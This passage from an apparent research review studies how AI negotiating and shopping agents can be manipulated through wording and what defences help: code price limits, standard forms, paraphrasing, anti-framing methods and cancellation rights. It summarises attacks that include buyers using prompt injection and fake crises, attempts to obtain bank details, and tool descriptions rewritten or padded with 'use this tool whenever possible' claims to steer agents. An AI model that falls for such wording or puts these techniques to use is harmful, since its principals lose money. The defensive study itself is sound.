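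The shop loses in both cases. It earns $10 per buyer with the steady agent, but with the fragile one it earns about $4.30 when 20% of the variance is common and $2.50 when 80% is. In the 20% case, most of the loss comes from turning away buyers who bid well above the lamp's cost. If a buyer can bid again after a refusal, its own surplus may not fall at all, because it can start low and try other wordings before raising its bid.

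## Defences that reduce the counterparty's control over the wording

A principal can't stop a counterparty from searching for damaging wording, but it can keep that wording away from the model that decides, or keep the model's decision from turning into a bad deal. Researchers developed many of these methods for other problems, such as fairness or the choice of software tools, and have rarely tested them against an opponent who tries to evade them.

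### A price limit in ordinary code

If an agent is buying a lamp that is worth $80 to its principal, the principal can put a few lines of code between the agent and the payment system to reject any purchase above $80. The seller's wording can't affect this check, because the price is its only input. As long as $80 is the right figure and the price includes every fee, the agent can't buy the lamp at a loss.

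The code does nothing about prices between $40 and $80. If the agent would pay $60 under ordinary wording but the seller finds wording that gets it to pay $79, the purchase still passes the check, and the principal's surplus falls from $20 to $1.

The principal could set a lower limit. Suppose that sellers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $80, and that every seller has wording that makes the agent pay whatever the code allows. With a limit of L dollars, the agent can buy from a fraction (L − 40)/40 of the sellers and gains 80 − L each time. Its average surplus per seller is

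(80 − L) × (L − 40) / 40

The agent's average gain is zero with a limit of $80, $7.50 with a limit of $70, and highest, at $10, with a limit of $60. An agent that was immune to wording and split every surplus evenly would also gain $10 on average, but it would buy from all the sellers instead of half of them. A low limit therefore saves money on each purchase but rules out other worthwhile purchases.

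In ordinary bargaining, a limit at the reservation price may prevent few losses. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against a simulated opponent. Seven models committed no serious rule violations, such as breaking their price limit, and the worst model committed them in 2.1% of negotiations. But when a deal was possible, the models' average share of the surplus ranged from 19% for GPT-4o-mini to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, so these principals stood to lose mostly from poor results within the limit.

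The code has more to do when counterparties are hostile. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a seller's agent against 50 difficult buyers with profiles written by a language model. Some invented personal crises to get a lower price, some tried to obtain the seller's bank details, and others used prompt injection. The seller's minimum price was $90 and the buyer's budget was $120.

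| Protection | Negotiations with a violation | Deals with no violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules restated in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Price floor in code | 42% | 50% |
| All rules in code, which blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| All rules in code, which also corrects offers | 0% | 94% |

Restating the rules to the model didn't help. The price floor more than halved the violations, and the rest presumably involved other rules, such as the ban on off-platform payment. Blocking every violation left many negotiations without a deal, so the full system replaces a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the floor is $90 and the agent offers $85, the buyer sees $90.

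A buyer could learn the exact floor from this correction. A buyer who talks the agent into two or three low offers will see $90 each time, and can then refuse to pay more. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could work out the limit and hold the price there, but did not test this. Repeating the agent's previous offer would probably be safer than moving to the floor.

The full system also reduced the seller's average gain over the floor in the main test with GPT-5.4, from about $27.50 to $18.60. That comparison overstates how well the unprotected seller did, because the measure counts a sale below the floor as zero instead of a loss. Qwen-3.5's average gain rose slightly.

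The code must also distinguish offers from other prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives agents one command for sending messages and others for handling offers, so a program can detect any deal beyond an agent's limit.

A second language model is a less reliable check than code. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a model wrote five negotiating messages, each of which missed at least one requirement that its prompt left out. A judge model approved four. The paper argues that a judge built from the same model has the same blind spots. Another possible explanation is that the judge was given the same prompt, which omitted those requirements.

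### Putting offers into a standard form

A standard form might have boxes for the item, quantity, price and delivery date. If a buyer bids $38 for the shop's lamp and adds a story about a treaty on lamp prices, the agent receives only "price: $38". The form removes the message's tone, emphasis and ordering.

Some evidence suggests that agents earn more when tone is removed from a counterparty's messages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a program set the simulated opponents' prices, and a language model put each move into words. Some opponents' messages carried cues about their attitude, while others' messages had these cues muted. All 13 models earned less when the cues were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available surplus. The loss shrank for all 11 models retested with real product descriptions and price histories, typically by 4 points. However, nobody had searched for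 especially damaging cues.

Forms can make a bigger difference when the wording competes with a fact. In some of Wang's trials, the praised tool had a limit too low for the task. GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 49% of these trials when the descriptions were in prose, 75% when the limits were listed in separate fields next to the praise, and 88% when the praise was also removed. With prose descriptions and no praise for either tool, it chose the capable tool 84% of the time, so the form worked mostly by weakening the effect of the praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields helped only after the praise was removed.

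Some errors remained even when the tools were described with fields alone. GPT-5.4-nano chose correctly only 70% of the time when the task involved a 300 MB file and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB, so a form should use the same units as the task. The model was also still 20 points more likely to choose a tool in the second position, down from 71 points with prose, so whoever compares forms also has to randomize their order.

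A form does not stop a counterparty from making false claims. Using fewer fields limits what a counterparty can do with the form, but also gives the agent less information. For example, if a form has a field for the supplier's current price, a buyer can enter $30 when the true price is $40. Removing the field prevents that lie, but an honest buyer then cannot report a real price cut.

Sellers can also fill in a form selectively. The seller of a used laptop might describe the battery's condition but leave the repair history blank. The form can at least show the blank as "not stated", which an agent is more likely to notice than an omission in free text. It can also require both sides of a statistic, such as the chance of success and the chance of failure. Giving both together removed nearly all of the framing effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*.

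If the counterparty fills in the form, ordinary code can check that each box contains a number or an allowed option. If a model fills it in from a free-text message, the counterparty's wording still reaches a model, which might overlook a fee or enter a discounted price without its conditions. Separating instructions from data would stop that model from obeying commands in the message but not from misreading it. The agent can catch some of these errors by asking the counterparty to confirm the completed form.

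Payment protocols already use this kind of confirmation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines four of them, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an AP2 user first signs a "mandate" that authorizes a shopping agent to act after the user has left. The merchant signs a checkout with the sale details. The final mandates include a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents, so a payment applied to a different checkout will fail verification. Mandates also expire, and their signatures reveal any tampering, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026).

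These signatures stop a seller from agreeing to $60 and charging $79, but not from talking the agent into $79 before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) similarly points out that AP2 verifies the cryptography but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Signatures could still discourage lies if the signed form included the seller's factual claims, because the buyer would have proof of what the seller said.

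### Asking about the same offer in several wordings

An agent can have a model paraphrase an offer several times instead of stripping it down, then judge each version separately and accept only if the judgements agree. This would defeat a manipulation that depends on exact wording. It would do much less against an idea that survives paraphrasing, such as comparing a bid with the asking price.

To see how much this matters, take the lamp shop again, where the lowest bid the agent will accept varies between wordings with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $5. Suppose that half of the variance comes from the idea and half from the exact words. The buyer tries 100 ideas and uses the best, and the agent makes fresh paraphrases of every bid:

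| How the agent decides | Chance that an ordinary $50 bid succeeds | Lowest price for a buyer with the best idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the bid as written | 50% | $37.50 |
| Averages over many paraphrases | 50% | $41.10 |
| Requires five paraphrases to agree | 17% | $45.20 |

Averaging removes the effect of the exact words, so the buyer can exploit only differences between ideas. These have a standard deviation of $3.54, and the best of 100 gains the buyer about $8.90. Requiring agreement raises the price further because even the least favorable of the five paraphrases must be accepted. But it also turns away most ordinary buyers who offer $50, even though a sale at that price would earn the shop $10. Only 17% of these bids, or one in six, succeed, because the idea's effect must be favorable enough to outweigh the worst of five equally variable phrasings. Paraphrasing would not help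 if the whole effect came from the idea.

A shop could limit the cost by requiring agreement only for bids near $40, where a mistake is most likely to cause a loss. It would also have to pay for the extra queries, but these cost little compared with a lamp.

No published experiment seems to have tested this rule on bargaining agents. The closest evidence comes from *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description to make agents choose it over four similar tools. Up to ten rounds of rewriting raised the tool's share of selections from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the agent's model. Paraphrasing the descriptions before the agent read them made the selections more even, but the researchers still call the underlying vulnerability an open challenge.

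Some of the paper's other results suggest why paraphrasing might not be enough. On five of the six models, the automated search worked less well than a stock sentence or two claiming that the tool was the best, that agents should use it whenever possible and that many people trusted it. A faithful paraphrase would keep all of those claims. A seller who knew about the defence could also paraphrase each candidate wording during their own search and keep the ones that still worked.

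An agent choosing between two listings can at least compare them twice, with the order reversed the second time. When Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano tools with identical descriptions, the model was 72 percentage points more likely to choose a tool when it was listed first than when it was listed second. Swapping the order would therefore have exposed an inconsistent choice in at least 72% of pairs. When the two choices differ, the agent could treat the listings as equal and choose the cheaper one.

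### Making the model's own answers more stable

Other methods are meant to make the model itself less sensitive to framing. Two from 2026 had large reported gains, but neither involves bargaining or was tested against an adversary.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have a model answer a question, restate it in the opposite frame, write a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its answer. They tested this on eight small models with questions about social stereotypes, such as who is more likely to be at fault in a story that doesn't contain the answer. The difference in bias between positively and negatively worded questions fell by an average of 92%, and overall bias fell by 93%.

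The correct response to these questions was always "unknown", so a model could become more consistent by becoming more cautious. A trading agent that became more cautious would turn down good deals. The gains were also smaller on a test of harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but asking the model to revise its answer had already reduced it to 2.4.

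The method takes four model calls per question. The original wording is still present when the model writes its guideline, so a counterparty could look for text that influences all the steps at once. Lim and colleagues note that adversarial prompts might get around the method.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues use a method called VALIGN to change the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They ask the model what values guide its decisions and record its activity as it processes the question. They also record how the activity changes when a description becomes more vivid or emphasizes a different time horizon. During a decision, VALIGN pushes the activity towards what was recorded for the question about values and removes the components most affected by the changes in description. The model also receives a short instruction to step back from how the situation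 is presented.

The table shows how often a change of frame changed the model's decision:

| Model | Untreated | Told to be objective | VALIGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Asking for objectivity made all three models less consistent, and so did asking them to reason first. Two coin tosses disagree half the time, so disagreement rates just over 50% suggest that the instruction disrupted the models' decisions altogether rather than just making them more sensitive to framing.

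VALIGN's parts also depend on one another, so a developer who applied only some of them could make a model's decisions less consistent than with no treatment. Without the step that removes frame-sensitive components, Llama changed its decision in 45.6% of cases when the time horizon changed, compared with 30.2% with no treatment and 13.3% with the full method.

Hwang and colleagues tested VALIGN on the same types of frame that they built it around. A counterparty free to choose any frame could search for one that affects the model in some other way. Even in the best result, 13% of decisions remained open to change. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so most firms that rent a model from a large provider cannot use it.

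A stable agent isn't necessarily a good bargainer, either. An agent that always pays $79 for the $80 lamp is perfectly insensitive to framing. Training can target the surplus directly, as *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* does for a buyer running on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After each deal, the buyer receives a reward of

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

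With a budget of $80 and a seller's cost of $40, the model would get a reward of 0 for paying $80, 0.75 for paying $50 and 1 for paying $40. It would get 0 for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget. A price limit in code would allow both $79 and $50, but this reward gives the model a reason to hold out for $50.

Training reduced the share of negotiations in which the buyer exceeded its budget from 10.35% to 0.10%. Its share of the surplus in the deals it closed rose from 24% to 84%. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer. But it reached a deal in only 75% of the negotiations where one was possible, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

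The published results don't show how the trained buyer would do against an opponent that adapted to it, and the same is true of the warning rules distilled from lost games. A convincing test would involve training the buyer, letting a new opponent search for ways to exploit it, and reporting the worst deals the buyer accepted.

Labels on individual offers may work better than general instructions. A "Sponsored" label made four of Wang's five models choose a heavily promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points, whereas a general warning about commercial partners affected only one model. Labels help an agent choose between sponsored and neutral listings, so they can't help much in a negotiation, where every offer comes from an interested party.

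### The right to cancel

Some protections change what a seller can gain from the wording of an offer without restricting the wording itself. Buyers in the European Union, for example, can return most online purchases within 14 days for any reason. *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) models how such a right affects a seller who uses framing.

In the model, the buyer chooses in two stages. In the shop, the frame affects how much each product seems worth, and the buyer takes whichever looks best. After the frame's effect wears off, the buyer keeps the product if it is worth at least its price and otherwise returns it for a full refund.

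Suppose a buyer values a basic lamp at $50 and a better one at $80, and the law requires the seller to offer the basic lamp for $30. Without framing, the seller can charge at most $60 for the better lamp, because at that price either lamp gives the buyer a surplus of $20. If a frame makes the better lamp's advantage seem $15 larger than it is, the seller can charge $75 and the buyer will still choose that lamp. When the frame wears off, the buyer keeps the lamp rather than returning it, because it is still worth $5 more than it cost, although the basic lamp would have given a surplus of $20.

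If the frame added $25 instead, the buyer would agree to pay $85 in the shop but return the lamp later. The highest price at which the buyer would keep the lamp is $80. The seller can therefore use framing to steer the buyer from one acceptable deal to a worse one, but can't keep a sale that leaves the buyer worse off than buying nothing. The right to cancel thus gives the buyer the same protection as a price limit in code, with the same limitation.

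That boundary moves if returns cost money. A buyer who would have to pay $5 to send the lamp back will keep it at any price up to $85. And if the seller knows that the lamp is worth $80 to the buyer and doesn't have to offer a basic one, it can charge $80 without any framing. The buyer in the example had a surplus to lose only because the basic lamp was also available.

Very strong frames can also hurt the seller. When customers differ, such a frame may attract those with less money to spend to a premium product that they later return. Salant and Siegel show that the seller may then do better without the frame.

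The model assumes that the effect of framing is temporary, which is plausible for a person who leaves a shop where music is playing but much less so for an AI agent. If the agent rereads the same conversation an hour later, it is about as likely to accept the offer as before, because the text is the same. Requiring two separate acceptances would reduce the success rate of a wording that works half the time to 25%. However, a wording that works 95% of the time would still succeed in about 90% of attempts, and a counterparty that has searched carefully will use one of those.

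A second review of an agent's purchase is useful only if it uses different information from the first. The principal could start a fresh copy of the agent, give it only the signed terms and the original instructions, and ask whether to keep the purchase. Or a person who has never seen the seller's messages could review it. Either reviewer could still believe a false claim in the signed terms. A review after delivery can also check the product itself.

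Cancellation rights mostly protect buyers. A shop whose agent has sold a $40 lamp for $38 may have no right to cancel unless its terms include one. Returns also cost honest sellers money, and buyers' agents could increase that cost by ordering from five shops and cancelling four of the orders.

### Competition and price formats

If wording helps one seller charge more, another seller can undercut it only if buyers can compare the two offers. Piccione and Spiegler (2010), in *Price Competition under Limited Comparability*, study two firms that sell identical products and choose a price and a format for presenting it. The buyer starts with one of the firms at random and switches only if it can compare the two formats and the other firm's price is lower.

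Suppose two firms each sell a lamp that costs the firm $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. If the buyer can compare offers across all formats, the firms undercut each other until the price reaches $40, so neither gains from its choice of format.

The result changes if the firms can make their prices hard to compare. In one of Piccione and Spiegler's examples, firms can quote prices in one major currency or several minor ones. Suppose there are four minor currencies, and the buyer has a 50% chance of knowing the exchange rate between the major currency and any given minor one, but never knows the rate between two minor ones.

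A firm can then charge the full $80 and pick a minor currency at random. If its rival uses the major currency, the buyer can compare the prices half the time. If its rival uses a minor currency, the buyer can compare them only when the two currencies match, which is a quarter of the time. The firm therefore keeps at least half of the buyers who start with it. Half of all buyers start with it, and each one it keeps is worth $40, so it earns at least $10 per buyer in the market. The rival can do the same, so together they take at least $20 of the $40 surplus.

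Piccione and Spiegler show that the firms earn more than this minimum whenever the number of minor currencies multiplied by the chance of knowing an exchange rate is greater than one. Here that product is two. Firms quote low prices in the major currency and hide high prices by quoting them in minor ones. Hiding a price makes comparison less likely, which also helps the firm's rival.

Reducing the number of currencies or teaching buyers the exchange rates would lower prices in this example. But in slightly more complex markets, rules that make some formats easier to compare can weaken competition, because firms change their formats in response. If a marketplace standardizes only the headline price, sellers might move their charges into delivery fees or subscription terms.

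AI agents can convert currencies instantly, so the simplest trick, quoting prices in different currencies, shouldn't work on them. Long contracts with conditional fees are harder to compare. Some agents also don't compare offers. The shopping assistants in *Magentic Marketplace* often accepted the first proposal they received, so a cheaper rival that replied second gained little from its lower price.

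A buyer's agent can remove much of sellers' incentive to write unclear offers by ignoring any offer that doesn't fit a standard form. In the model, hiding a price is profitable because a confused buyer stays with its first seller. If the buyer left instead, the seller would lose the sale. The agent would miss some good but unusual offers, and the rule is useful only when there are other sellers.

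Comparable offers can also tighten the price limit in the code. If another seller makes a firm, signed offer of the same lamp for $50, code can immediately lower the agent's reservation price from $80 to $50. The first seller can then get at most $50, whatever wording it uses, and the principal keeps a surplus of at least $30. This works best for identical goods. If the first seller's lamp is brighter, a model has to judge how much the extra light is worth, and the seller can try to influence that judgement.
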